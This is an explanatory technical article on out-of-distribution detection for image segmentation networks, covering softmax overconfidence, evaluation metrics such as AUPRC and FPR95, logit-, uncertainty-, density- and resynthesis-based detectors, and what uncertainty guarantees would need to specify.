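# Out-of-distribution detection for image segmentation networks, and whether uncertainty guarantees extend to high-dimensional inputs

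## Why segmentation networks fail on unfamiliar inputs

Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel of an image to one class from a fixed list, such as road, car and pedestrian in a driving system, or organs and kinds of tissue in a hospital. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs, or parts of inputs, that come from a different distribution than the training data, such as a sofa on a motorway or a scan from an unfamiliar make of machine. Segmentation needs such a detector because the network on its own will give the sofa a label from the list, often with high confidence.

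Deep-learning researchers first studied the problem in classifiers, which give one label to an entire image. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed a simple detector and a way to test it. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the name "OOD detection" to 2017. Researchers then applied the idea to segmentation by scoring every pixel separately. Statisticians have methods that attach guarantees to a model's uncertainty, such as a bound on how often it errs. Researchers still disagree about whether such guarantees hold for inputs as large as a photograph and for objects that nobody anticipated.

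### From an image to per-pixel probabilities

Segmentation networks grew out of image classifiers. Classifiers of the early 2010s ended in layers that discarded all spatial information and produced one vector of class scores. In *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016) pointed out that these layers are equivalent to convolutions (filters that slide across the image) whose filter covers the whole input. With the layers rewritten this way, the network accepts an image of any size and returns a grid of score vectors. The grid is coarse. AlexNet, a well-known classifier, gives 10 by 10 cells for an image of 500 by 500 pixels. Further layers therefore interpolate the grid back to full resolution, and extra connections bring in fine detail from earlier in the network. Training minimises a classification loss over all labelled pixels.

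For each pixel the network ends up with a vector of $K$ numbers, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, one per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest $p_k$, and researchers usually call that largest value the network's confidence.

Much of the work on driving uses the class list of Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from 50 cities, most of them German. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) defined 30 classes and dropped the rarest from the benchmark, which left 19. So $K = 19$, and the probabilities at each pixel sum to one, with no output for "none of these". This assumes that the true class of every pixel is on the list, which *From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025) calls the closed-set assumption.

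Cityscapes has a "void" label for regions that the annotators could not place in a class. But training and evaluation both ignore void pixels, so the network is never corrected for what it outputs there. Ordinary training also doesn't teach the network to express ignorance by spreading its probability evenly, about 5.3% for each of 19 classes. Every pixel that counts toward the loss has exactly one right answer, and the loss falls as the probability of that answer approaches one. Adding a twentieth class for everything else would require training examples of whatever the other 19 leave out.

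Newer architectures still use a fixed list of classes. *RbA* (2022), a paper on detecting unknown regions, builds on Mask2Former, a network that proposes 100 candidate regions instead of classifying pixels one at a time. Mask2Former still assigns each region a class using a softmax over $K$ known classes.

### Why confidence can be high on unfamiliar input

A small example shows how little the softmax value reveals about familiarity. Take three classes only (truck, car, building) and four sets of logits.

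| Logits for truck, car, building | Probability of truck |
|---|---|
| 10, 6, 5 | 97.6% |
| 1, −3, −4 | 97.6% |
| 5, 3, 2.5 | 82.1% |
| 20, 12, 10 | 99.96% |

The top row might be a real truck. In the row beneath it, every logit is nine lower, as could happen with an object that doesn't closely resemble any class on the list. The probabilities are identical because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. They reflect how far "truck" is ahead of "car", but not whether either label fits. The two lower rows are the top row halved and doubled. Multiplying all the logits by the same factor raises or lowers the confidence without changing the ranking of the classes.

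Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed the high confidence they saw to the exponential in the softmax formula, which turns a modest lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits, and its mean confidence was 91% on random noise and 92% on letters in various typefaces. Yet a randomly chosen digit received higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. Because confidence still ranked the inputs fairly well, despite being badly wrong as a probability, detectors that use it alone are worth trying.

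The exponential produces a confident prediction only when the logits differ. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that the logits of a ReLU network must differ by more and more as the input moves away from the data. ReLU is the function $\max(0,t)$, which many networks apply after each layer. The theorem states that for almost every input $x$ and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a factor $\alpha$ such that the network gives some class a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$ on the scaled input $\alpha x$. As $\alpha$ grows, that probability tends to one.

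The proof is short. ReLU is straight on either side of its kink, so a network built from ReLUs and linear layers cuts the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions, and inside each region the logits are affine functions of the input (a linear part plus a constant). Now travel outwards from the origin along the ray $\alpha x$. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot re-enter it, and there are only finitely many regions, so beyond some distance the ray stays in one region for good. There each logit has the form

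$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k .$$

One class has the steepest slope $\langle v_k, x\rangle$. (Ties are negligible as long as no two classes have identical weight vectors $v_k$ in that region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very weak.) Its logit's lead over the others grows linearly with $\alpha$, so its softmax probability approaches one. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides all logits by a constant, slows this rise but does not change the limit.

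The theorem does not directly apply to images, as the paper acknowledges, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and a photograph cannot be scaled up without limit. The paper also tests how much random noise must be scaled up before a network's confidence reaches 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a classifier of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. When the scaled noise was forced back into the valid range, each of the four ordinarily trained networks tested still gave at least 98.7% of the resulting images a confidence above 95%.

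Less contrived inputs gave less extreme results. The CIFAR-10 classifier had a mean confidence of 95% on its own test images, 80% on photographs of house numbers, 76% on pictures from CIFAR-100 (a related set with other classes) and 83% on noise. Hein and colleagues then retrained it to assign equal probability to every class on noise and on the nearby inputs where it was most confident. Mean confidence fell to 10% on noise, the lowest possible with ten classes, and to 26% on house numbers, but stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100. The retraining lowered confidence on inputs that look nothing like the training data, but not on unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs, which is the case that matters on a road.

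A fully convolutional segmentation network made of ReLUs, pooling and linear interpolation is also piecewise affine, so the argument holds for the logits of each pixel. The proof does not cover networks that use smoother functions in place of ReLU, but the digit classifier that was 91% confident on noise used one of those (GELU), so the behaviour is not peculiar to ReLU. The theorem also does not cover a sofa on the road, which changes only a few thousand pixels within a valid image. It is better read as showing that standard segmentation networks lack a safeguard that would lower their confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, an older design that has this safeguard. Its outputs depend on the distance to stored training points, and its class probabilities provably become almost even far from all of them.

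### Unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar conditions

An input can be unfamiliar because it contains new kinds of object, which is called semantic shift, or because familiar kinds of object look different, which is called covariate shift. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a system with no bicycle class, and driving at night is a covariate shift for a system trained only on daylight images. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same, where $X$ is the input and $Y$ is the label. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) counts imaging view, image quality, acquisition protocol and patient group as covariates, because none of them changes what the organ is.

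The two shifts call for different responses. As Yang and colleagues explain, researchers mostly use covariate shift to test whether a model generalises, hoping that it will still predict correctly. Under semantic shift, no class on the model's list is correct, so the model should make no prediction. Whether it is useful for a detector to flag every snowy image therefore depends on how well the segmentation network still handles snow.

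In practice, covariate and semantic shift are both matters of degree. Heavy rain and snow were deliberately left out of Cityscapes, so they are a covariate shift for any network trained on it. But conditions also vary within the dataset. Cordts and colleagues found that a trial network scored 4.5 percentage points better on images from cold days than on the whole test set, and they suspect the reason is softer light under cloud. The boundaries between classes can also be unclear. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark for unknown objects in street scenes, Chan, Lis and colleagues ask whether a van or a rickshaw counts as a car. The two shifts often occur together, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that a change in where a system operates can cause both. For example, a network trained in Stuttgart and then used in Delhi has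 to segment unfamiliar vehicles and unfamiliar road surfaces.

Unfamiliar inputs also differ in how much of the image is unfamiliar. A photograph of a beach is entirely unfamiliar to a driving network, so one flag for the whole image would be enough. When a crate lies on an otherwise ordinary street, the detector has to find the crate's pixels. A single score averaged over the image can easily miss the crate, because almost every other pixel is normal. A per-pixel detector can have the opposite problem, flagging most of a wet road because its threshold suits dry asphalt.

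Researchers do not agree on terminology. Chan and colleagues define an anomaly as an object that fits none of the training classes. This excludes a car in a novel colour, although they acknowledge that other papers would call it an anomaly. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) reserves "anomaly" for rare instances within the known distribution, such as an atypical vehicle, and uses "OOD" for entirely unknown categories. In medical imaging, anomaly segmentation can mean outlining diseased tissue. *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2022) notes that deep-learning papers often use anomaly, novelty, outlier and OOD interchangeably. A claim that a method "detects anomalies" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which definition is meant.

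### From a score to an alarm

A detector for segmentation produces an OOD score map, in which a pixel's score is higher where the input looks less like the training data. Someone has to choose a threshold $\delta$, and the system treats pixels with scores above $\delta$ as OOD.

At a given threshold, recall is the share of OOD pixels that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged pixels that are OOD. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision.

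Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms in a large image. A Cityscapes frame measures 2048 by 1024 pixels, or 2,097,152 in total, and the camera took 17 frames a second. A false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag about 21,000 pixels in each frame. These could form one square patch 145 pixels wide or about 210 scattered specks of 100 pixels each.

Suppose the frame contains one unknown object of 50 by 50 pixels, which is 0.12% of the image and about the share that obstacles take up in the road track of SegmentMeIfYouCan. A detector that catches 95% of the object at a false-positive rate of 1% flags 2,375 pixels correctly and about 20,900 incorrectly, so its precision is 10%. Its AUROC, a popular summary for classifiers that measures the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, would still be at least 94%.

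Researchers in segmentation therefore prefer the AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold moves. A perfect detector scores 100%. One that guesses at random scores 50% on AUROC, but on AUPRC it scores only the share of OOD pixels in the data, here 0.12%, so AUPRC values are not directly comparable between datasets with different shares of OOD pixels.

The other standard pixel measure, FPR95, is the share of in-distribution pixels that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD pixels, so lower is better. Papers on whole-image classification often swap the two classes. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), for example, reports the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution images. Finding the threshold for the segmentation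 version requires labelled examples of the unknown objects, which is awkward for anyone planning to use a detector.

In the protocol of Shoeb and colleagues, both measures pool pixels from the full test set, so large objects dominate them. If a scene contains a cow of 40,000 pixels and a box of 400, a detector that finds the cow but misses the box has a pixel recall of 99%, even though the box may be the object that a car hits.

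Component-level measures correct for this. A component is a connected group of pixels with the same label, roughly one object. Chan and colleagues score each true component by its overlap with the predicted regions that touch it, divided by the area that the two cover together, and they leave out of that area any pixels that belong to a neighbouring true component. The component counts as found (a true positive, TP) if the score exceeds a cut-off $\tau$, and as missed (a false negative, FN) if it does not. A predicted region counts as a false positive (FP) if the share of its pixels that are truly OOD is $\tau$ or less. The F1 score combines the counts:

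$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The benchmark reports the average over cut-offs from 0.25 to 0.75. In the scene with the cow and the box, a perfect outline of the cow and nothing else gives an F1 of 0.67, well below 99%.

Computing the F1 score also requires a threshold $\delta$ to turn the score map into regions that can be counted. By default, the benchmark uses the threshold that gives the best pixel-level result on the test labels. This is a fair way to compare methods, but a car on the road has no test labels, so its threshold must be chosen in advance, and the same detector may do worse.

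### What a guarantee has to specify

All of these measures describe how a detector performed on one set of images. Chan and colleagues warn that their own benchmark cannot certify that a system is fit for deployment and is far from representing every possible anomaly. A guarantee, such as a supplier's promise that a detector "misses at most 5%", must also hold for images that nobody has taken yet.

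The 5% bound could apply to OOD pixels, to whole unknown objects, or to familiar pixels that the system labels wrongly. The cow and the box show how much the error rates for OOD pixels and unknown objects can differ. A bound on mislabeled familiar pixels may not involve unknown objects at all.

The meaning of a probabilistic guarantee depends on what is treated as random. That might be the draw of a new image from the same streets and camera, the draw of the labelled examples that set the threshold, or the random choices made in training. If the guarantee assumes that new images come from the same source as the old ones, it does not cover images taken during a first winter in another country.

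A guarantee that holds on average over all inputs can still fail for some of them. For example, a detector that finds every unknown object by day but only half of them at night misses 5% overall if one in ten such objects appears at night. That average is of little use to someone driving at night, when the detector misses 50%. A stronger guarantee would hold for each group of inputs separately, and the strongest would hold for every image.

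Dimension matters for the last of these questions. A network receives the frame of 2048 by 1024 pixels, with three colour values each, as a list of about 6.3 million numbers. The input is "high-dimensional" in the sense that each such image is one point in a space with 6.3 million dimensions. The output is larger still, with nearly 40 million logits for 19 classes. Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues note that classical estimates of how densely the data lie in a region fail in such spaces, and that the idea of a point's neighbourhood loses its meaning. A bound on the error at every point of some region has to account for all of those dimensions, while a bound on how often a per-image score crosses a threshold involves only one number per image, however many pixels the image has.

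## Detecting unknown regions with a network trained only on known classes

A detector has to reduce millions of input values to one score per pixel, and the easiest way to get that score is from the segmentation network itself. For each pixel, the network computes a vector of features, often several hundred numbers, and then uses them to compute the logits. Many researchers argue that these features and logits are enough to detect unfamiliar objects without collecting examples of them.

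To separate trucks from buildings, a network has to learn features that respond to wheels, cabs and windows. An object with few of these parts should produce a weak response, or one that matches no class well. This fits Hendrycks and Gimpel's finding that softmax confidence ranked familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones fairly well.

Using a network trained only on known classes also has practical advantages over training on stand-in outliers, which are objects from other datasets that take the place of the real unknowns. Choosing these objects means guessing what the network will encounter, and Shoeb and colleagues warn that a detector can overfit to them. In their experiments, two methods that trained on stand-in outliers also lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary classes by 1.6 and 2.5 percentage points of mIoU. (mIoU, mean intersection over union, divides the overlap between the predicted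 and true regions of a class by the total area they cover together, then averages over classes.) Computing a score from an already trained network does not change its predictions. Zhao and colleagues add that scores based on the output alone work even when a supplier delivers the network without its training data.

*Consensus Synergizes with Memory* (2021) raises the main objection, that softmax and logit scores have no mechanism for distinguishing unknown objects from difficult known ones. A known object, such as a distant cyclist in shadow, may also produce a weak or mixed response. Much of the work on these detectors has gone into telling the two kinds of object apart.

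### Scores computed from the logits

Most output scores come from image classification, and researchers apply them to each pixel separately. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) reports that the methods that worked best on whole images did not necessarily work best on pixels.

The table gives five scores, with signs chosen so that a higher value means a less familiar pixel.

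| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | $1-\max_k p_k$ |
| Entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ |
| Maximum logit | $-\max_k z_k$ |
| Standardized maximum logit | $-(z_{\hat y}-\mu_{\hat y})/\sigma_{\hat y}$ |
| Energy | $-T\log\sum_k e^{z_k/T}$ |

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class, and $\mu_{\hat y}$ and $\sigma_{\hat y}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the largest logit over all training pixels that the network assigns to that class. $T$ is a temperature, usually 1. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely.

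In a network with the classes truck, bus and building, a pixel on the side of a real truck might have logits of 10, 9.5 and 2. Their exponentials are 22,026, 13,360 and 7, which sum to about 35,394. The probability of "truck" is 22,026/35,394, or 62%, so the softmax score is 0.38. The maximum-logit score is −10, and the energy is −log 35,394, or −10.47. By comparison, a pixel on a crate might have logits of 5, 2 and 1.

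| | Truck (10, 9.5, 2) | Crate (5, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Entropy | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Maximum-logit score | −10 | −5 |
| Energy | −10.47 | −5.07 |

The real truck looks less familiar than the crate when measured by softmax score or entropy, because the network can hardly distinguish the truck from a bus. Any softmax threshold that flags the crate therefore also flags the truck. When measured by maximum logit or energy, the crate looks less familiar, because no class has a high logit for it.

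Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the maximum logit because a familiar object's softmax probability spreads over several classes when a network has many similar ones. The maximum logit's advantage should therefore grow with the number of classes, and their results are consistent with this. Its AUROC was 90.2%, against 90.1% for softmax, with ten classes of small photographs, and 86% against 76% with 365 kinds of scene.

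They also trained a network on a driving dataset after removing every image that contained a motorcycle, bicycle or train. When those objects appeared at test time, FPR95 was 24.5% for softmax and 14.0% for maximum logit. In a simulated driving environment, they also tried using the probability of an existing "background" class, which covered everything outside the other classes, as an OOD score. Its FPR95 was 69%, worse than the 34% for softmax.

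The energy score uses all the logits but stays close to the maximum logit. At $T=1$, the sum of exponentials lies between its largest term and $K$ times that term, so the two scores differ by at most $\log K$, or 2.94 for 19 classes. They differ most when many classes have equally high logits.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, explained with a short piece of algebra why energy can work where softmax fails. Taking the logarithm of the largest softmax probability gives

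$$\log \max_k p_k = z_{\max} - \log\sum_k e^{z_k} = z_{\max} + E ,$$

where $E$ is the energy. For familiar inputs $z_{\max}$ tends to be high and $E$ tends to be low, so adding them cancels much of the signal. In one of their examples, a familiar photograph and a picture of a house number received confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Over six sets of unfamiliar images, the share that the detector wrongly accepted when it accepted 95% of familiar images fell from 51% with softmax to 33% with energy. The gain was not uniform. On pictures of textures, energy had the lower AUROC.

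Liu and colleagues also interpret energy as a measure of how probable the input is, because ordinary training lowers energy on the training data. The link is weaker than this suggests, because adding the same constant to all of a pixel's logits changes its energy but not its softmax probabilities, and therefore not the training loss. Since ordinary training does not fix the energy level for each input, the case for using energy as a detector depends on results like those above.

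**Standardizing by class.** The same maximum logit can mean different things for different classes, which is a problem when a single threshold is applied to all of them. In *Standardized Max Logits*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021) found that unknown objects the network labelled "road" often had higher maximum logits than real trains in their test images.

Suppose that in training, pixels labelled "road" have a mean maximum logit of 14 and pixels labelled "train" have a mean of 7, both with a standard deviation of 2. If the network labels a box on the road as "road" with a maximum logit of 9, the raw logit gives the box a lower OOD score than a typical "train" pixel at 7. After standardizing by label, the box is 2.5 standard deviations below the mean for its label and the "train" pixel is at the mean for its own, so the box has the higher OOD score. The means and standard deviations come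 from one pass over the training images and require no further training.

Jung and colleagues measured the effect on 100 validation images from Fishyscapes Lost & Found, a set of photographs of real obstacles on German roads. Standardizing alone cut FPR95 from 38.1% to 15.5% and raised AUPRC from 18.8% to 27.6%.

**Borders between objects.** Many of the remaining false alarms lie along the outlines of known objects. At the edge of a car, the network's prediction changes from "road" to "car" within a few pixels. If both logits are 10 where the prediction changes, the maximum softmax probability is at most 50%, which can trigger a false alarm in a softmax detector, while the maximum logit may have fallen only from 12 to 10. Hendrycks and colleagues call this change a "hand-off" between classes and suggest it as a reason why the maximum logit gave fewer false alarms at borders than softmax,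 though still many.

Jung and colleagues remove these alarms by overwriting the scores at borders. They first mark every pixel within 8 pixels of a change in predicted class. Each marked pixel that has unmarked pixels in the 3-by-3 square around it takes their average score. They then shrink the marked border by 2 pixels and repeat, for four rounds in all, so that scores from the interior of each object spread towards its edge. A smoothing filter then evens out isolated specks. Together the two steps raised AUPRC from 27.6% to 36.6%. On raw maximum logits the same steps lowered AUPRC slightly, probably because averaging mixes values from classes with different scales. Jung and colleagues concede that the smoothing might erase an obstacle no bigger than the noise.

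On the benchmark's hidden test images, Shoeb and colleagues' detector reached an AUPRC of 31.1%, almost the same as the 31.3% for a method that involved retraining the network and used stand-in outliers. This is good evidence that the logits carry a usable signal. On a companion set with objects pasted into street scenes, the other method scored 97% and theirs 53%, but they point out that such images resemble those used to train detectors on outliers.

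Another of their experiments measured how much each detector's false alarms degrade segmentation. They set each detector's threshold to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels, ran it on ordinary Cityscapes images, and counted every flagged pixel as a segmentation error. The network's mIoU was 80.3% with no detector. It fell to 19.2% with maximum softmax probability, 26.2% with maximum logit and 68.7% with their full method. At that threshold, the softmax detector would make the segmentation nearly useless on streets with no unknown objects.

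### Uncertainty over the weights

All the scores so far come from a network with one set of weights. Many other sets of weights would fit the training data about equally well, but their predictions may differ on an object the data never covered. Bayesian methods treat the weights as random and measure how much the predictions differ.

Two common approximations are Monte Carlo (MC) dropout and ensembles. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step. MC dropout continues to do this after training, running the same image through the network $M$ times with different units switched off and comparing the outputs. An ensemble consists of $M$ networks trained separately, usually from different random starting points.

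Let $p^{(m)}$ be the class probabilities for a pixel on run $m$, let $\bar p$ be their average, and let $H$ be the entropy. The entropy of the average, called the predictive entropy, splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\!\left(p^{(m)}\right)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\!\left(p^{(m)}\right)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

The aleatoric part is the average uncertainty that remains once the weights are fixed. It reflects noise and ambiguity in the data, which more training images would not remove. The epistemic part is the rest, and comes from disagreement between the runs. Shoeb and colleagues formally define it as the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much one would expect to learn about the right weights from the pixel's true label. More training data can reduce it, which makes it the natural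 part to use for OOD detection.

At a pixel on the edge of a car, two networks might both give "road" 50% and "car" 50%, because the pixel contains some of each or because annotators drew the outline slightly differently from image to image. The predictive entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two classes, and all of it is aleatoric. If the pixel instead belongs to an unknown object, and one network gives "road" 99% while the other gives "car" 99%, the average is again 50% each and the predictive entropy is again 0.69, but 0.64 of it is epistemic. A detector that uses predictive entropy cannot distinguish the two pixels. Any street scene contains thousands of border pixels and most scenes contain no unknown object, so high entropy usually means a border.

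The epistemic part can also miss unknown objects. If both networks label the unknown object "road" with 99% confidence, they agree, and both parts of the entropy are close to zero. Ensemble members may well make the same confident mistake because they learn from the same images with the same class list. Shoeb and colleagues add that the two parts are strongly correlated in many practical settings, which makes them hard to separate. They also cite findings that the softmax entropy of a single network, which some detectors use as a substitute because it takes less computation, does not capture epistemic uncertainty.

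These methods have produced inconsistent results. Hendrycks and colleagues used the variance of each pixel's probabilities across dropout runs as an OOD score. Its FPR95 was better than softmax's on real photographs, at 17%, but far worse in the simulated environment, at 79%. Chan and colleagues found that both MC dropout and an ensemble were worse than maximum softmax probability at finding obstacles on the road. The theory is right about which kind of uncertainty a detector needs, but dropout and small ensembles appear to measure it poorly in segmentation.

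### Distance and density in feature space

The logits contain only part of the information in the network's features. In most segmentation networks the last layer is linear, so it turns a pixel's feature vector $h$ into logits by $z = Wh + b$. If $h$ has 256 entries and there are 19 classes, then at least 237 independent directions in feature space have no effect on any logit. An unknown object could differ from everything in the training set along those directions and still receive the logits of an ordinary piece of road. This is perhaps the best reason to think that the features contain information about unknown objects even where the output scores do not reveal it.

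The Mahalanobis distance is an early way to use the features. It assumes that the features of each class form a multivariate Gaussian, a cloud with mean $\mu_c$ whose shape is described by a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and scores a pixel by its distance to the nearest cloud:

$$s(h) = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ measures distance relative to how much the training features vary in each direction. If a class has a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a point 3 units from the mean is one standard deviation away if it lies in the first direction and six if it lies in the second. The score is the square of that number, so it is 1 in the first case and 36 in the second.

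Inverting $\Sigma$ is numerically unstable when some features barely vary or nearly duplicate each other. Hendrycks and colleagues repeatedly got invalid numbers for this reason when they tried the method on a classifier with 1,000 classes. The Gaussian assumption is also crude, since cars seen from the front and from the side may form two separate clusters, with the class mean in the empty space between them.

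Nearest-neighbour methods make no assumption about shape. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes a version that scores an input by the distance from its features to the $k$-th nearest training example. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) sets out the steps for a detector that works on patches of an image:

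1. Pass a few normal reference images through a fixed feature extractor, which returns one vector per patch.
2. Store all the vectors in a memory bank $\mathcal M$.
3. For each patch of a new image, find the stored vector that points in the most similar direction and use the remaining difference as the score:

$$s(h) = \min_{m \in \mathcal M}\left(1 - \frac{\langle h, m\rangle}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}\right)$$

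The score is 0 when the patch's feature vector points in the same direction as a stored one and 1 when the two vectors are at right angles. To score the whole image, the method averages only the highest 1% of patch scores, so a small crate can still raise the result. The feature extractor is DINOv2, a large vision model that Meta pretrained on unlabeled photographs.

**Normalizing flows.** It is also possible to estimate how densely the training features fill each part of feature space. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019), which introduced the road-obstacle images that Jung and colleagues used, does this with a normalizing flow on the features of DeepLab, a widely used segmentation network. A normalizing flow is an invertible function $g$ that training shapes so that it maps the features onto a standard Gaussian, whose density has a simple formula. The density of the original features then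 follows from the change-of-variables rule:

$$\log p(h) = \log \mathcal N\big(g(h);\,0,\,I\big) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial g}{\partial h}\right|$$

The second term accounts for how much $g$ stretches or compresses space around $h$. Computing a determinant for hundreds of dimensions is normally slow. Real-NVP, the design used in the benchmark, avoids this by leaving half of the coordinates unchanged at each step and scaling and shifting the other half by amounts that depend on the unchanged ones. The determinant is then the product of the scaling factors. The OOD score is $-\log p(h)$.

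A method that trains without unknown objects may still depend on them for its settings. Developers can choose between flow designs without unknown objects by comparing how well each fits held-out features from familiar images. But they must also choose which layer of the network to attach the flow to, and Fishyscapes compared layers by their AUPRC on labelled obstacle images. It tuned its nearest-neighbour detectors by the same kind of measure, which rose from 42% with one neighbour to 52% with twenty. ODIN, an image-level method that divides the logits by a temperature and slightly changes the input to increase the network's confidence, was originally tuned separately for each source of unfamiliar images, so Hendrycks and colleagues left it out of their main comparison.

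Density scores also have a conceptual problem. As Shoeb and colleagues note, rare but legitimate training examples lie where the density is low, so a density score can flag them as unknown. In image classification, density models have even assigned higher probability to other datasets than to their own. FlowEneDet, a later method in their review, is meant to make the score more specific. It trains a flow network using pixels that the segmentation network labelled correctly as positive examples and pixels that it labelled incorrectly as negative ones, so it still needs no objects from outside the class list.

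Other methods combine features and logits. ReAct caps every feature at a fixed maximum before the network computes its logits, which limits the overconfidence that a few extreme features can cause. Zhao and colleagues caution that the cap also alters the features of familiar inputs and can reduce accuracy. ViM measures the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. It scales this residual to the size of a logit and adds it to the softmax as an extra class, whose probability is the OOD score.

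PixOOD, a more recent detector, combines several of these ideas and trains without stand-in outliers. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) describes how it works. A frozen DINOv2 turns each image patch into a feature vector, and a small four-layer network converts that vector into one logit per known class. During training, a clustering algorithm condenses the patch vectors of each class into 1,000 prototypes, so a system with the 19 Cityscapes classes stores 19,000 vectors instead of one for every training patch. Because each class has many prototypes, cars seen from the front and cars seen from the side can have separate ones.

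For each class, PixOOD then reduces the patch's several hundred features to two coordinates, which makes densities much easier to estimate. It computes the ratio of the density of familiar patches of that class to a reference density for unfamiliar ones. Neyman and Pearson showed that thresholding this ratio detects the most unknowns for any given rate of false alarms, provided that both densities are correct.

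A raw ratio is hard to interpret, and its scale may vary by class. PixOOD therefore converts it into a rank among the familiar patches of the same class. If only 2% of familiar car patches have a ratio as low as the new patch's, the new patch is a poor example of a car. The detector flags a patch only when it is a poor example of every known class.

On one of the two benchmarks that Shoeb and colleagues compiled, PixOOD had the highest AUPRC of all 16 methods, including those trained with stand-in outliers. This is the best single result for the view that training doesn't require examples of the unknown. However, the reference density for unfamiliar patches is still an assumption about the unknown, even though no examples went into it. And although the labelled training was restricted to known classes, DINOv2 learned from a very broad collection of photographs, which probably includes many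 of the objects that count as unknown in the tests.

### Reconstructing the image from its labels

Reconstruction methods look for unknown objects where an image doesn't match the labels the network gives it. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already suggested judging an input by how well a network can reconstruct it. The simplest version is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then restores it. If it is trained only on familiar images, it should restore unfamiliar regions badly. Such detectors have worked for brain scans and factory products, where normal images look much alike. Hendrycks and colleagues tested an autoencoder on their simulated street scenes, where it had an FPR95 of 92%, little better than chance. They suspect that the scenes were too complex for it.

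*Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019) uses a segmentation network to predict a label map from a photograph, then a generative model to generate a new street scene from the label map alone. The new scene shows roughly the same things as the photograph where the labels are right, but it shows bare asphalt where the network labelled a sofa "road".

A second network, the discrepancy network, learns which differences between the original photograph and the repainted one matter. Subtracting one image from the other would not isolate the sofa, because the label "car" does not record colour and a red car may be repainted blue. The discrepancy network receives the label map and features of both images, computes how well the two sets of features correlate at each point, and uses all of this to produce a score map.

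The researchers were able to train the discrepancy network using only known classes because they treated an unknown object as a special case of a wrong label. They took correct label maps from the training set, replaced the labels of some objects at random (so that a car might become vegetation), and generated an image from each altered map. The network learned to find the pixels inside the relabeled objects.

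This reframing is the method's main attraction, but it also limits what the method can detect. The detector cannot find a sofa if the generator produces something sofa-like in its place. It may also flag a familiar object that the network has mislabeled, which is useful but doesn't indicate an unknown object. Chan and colleagues found that resynthesis located unknown objects better than the softmax, Mahalanobis, dropout and density methods they tried, but they regard the discrepancy network as its bottleneck. Its successor, SynBoost, also gives the discrepancy network the segmentation network's uncertainty. Chan and colleagues class SynBoost among the methods that need outlier data, while Shoeb and colleagues list it as using none, so its results are uncertain evidence that unknown objects can be detected without training on examples of them.

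Later versions narrow the task. A car mainly needs to know whether the road ahead is clear, and road surfaces are easier to reproduce than entire streets. Road inpainting, one of the methods that Chan and colleagues tested, fills in parts of the road from their surroundings and compares the result with the photograph. Shoeb and colleagues describe JSRNet, a module that attaches to a fixed segmentation network and learns only what roads look like, so that anything it cannot reproduce as road receives a high score. A successor called DaCUP changes this design in several ways:

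- It squeezes the features through a narrow bottleneck, to cope better with many kinds of road surface.
- It adds a score based on distance in feature space.
- It tries to fill in each suspicious region from the road around it, and drops the alarm if the filled-in patch matches the original. A tar patch or a painted line may pass this test, while a box should fail it.

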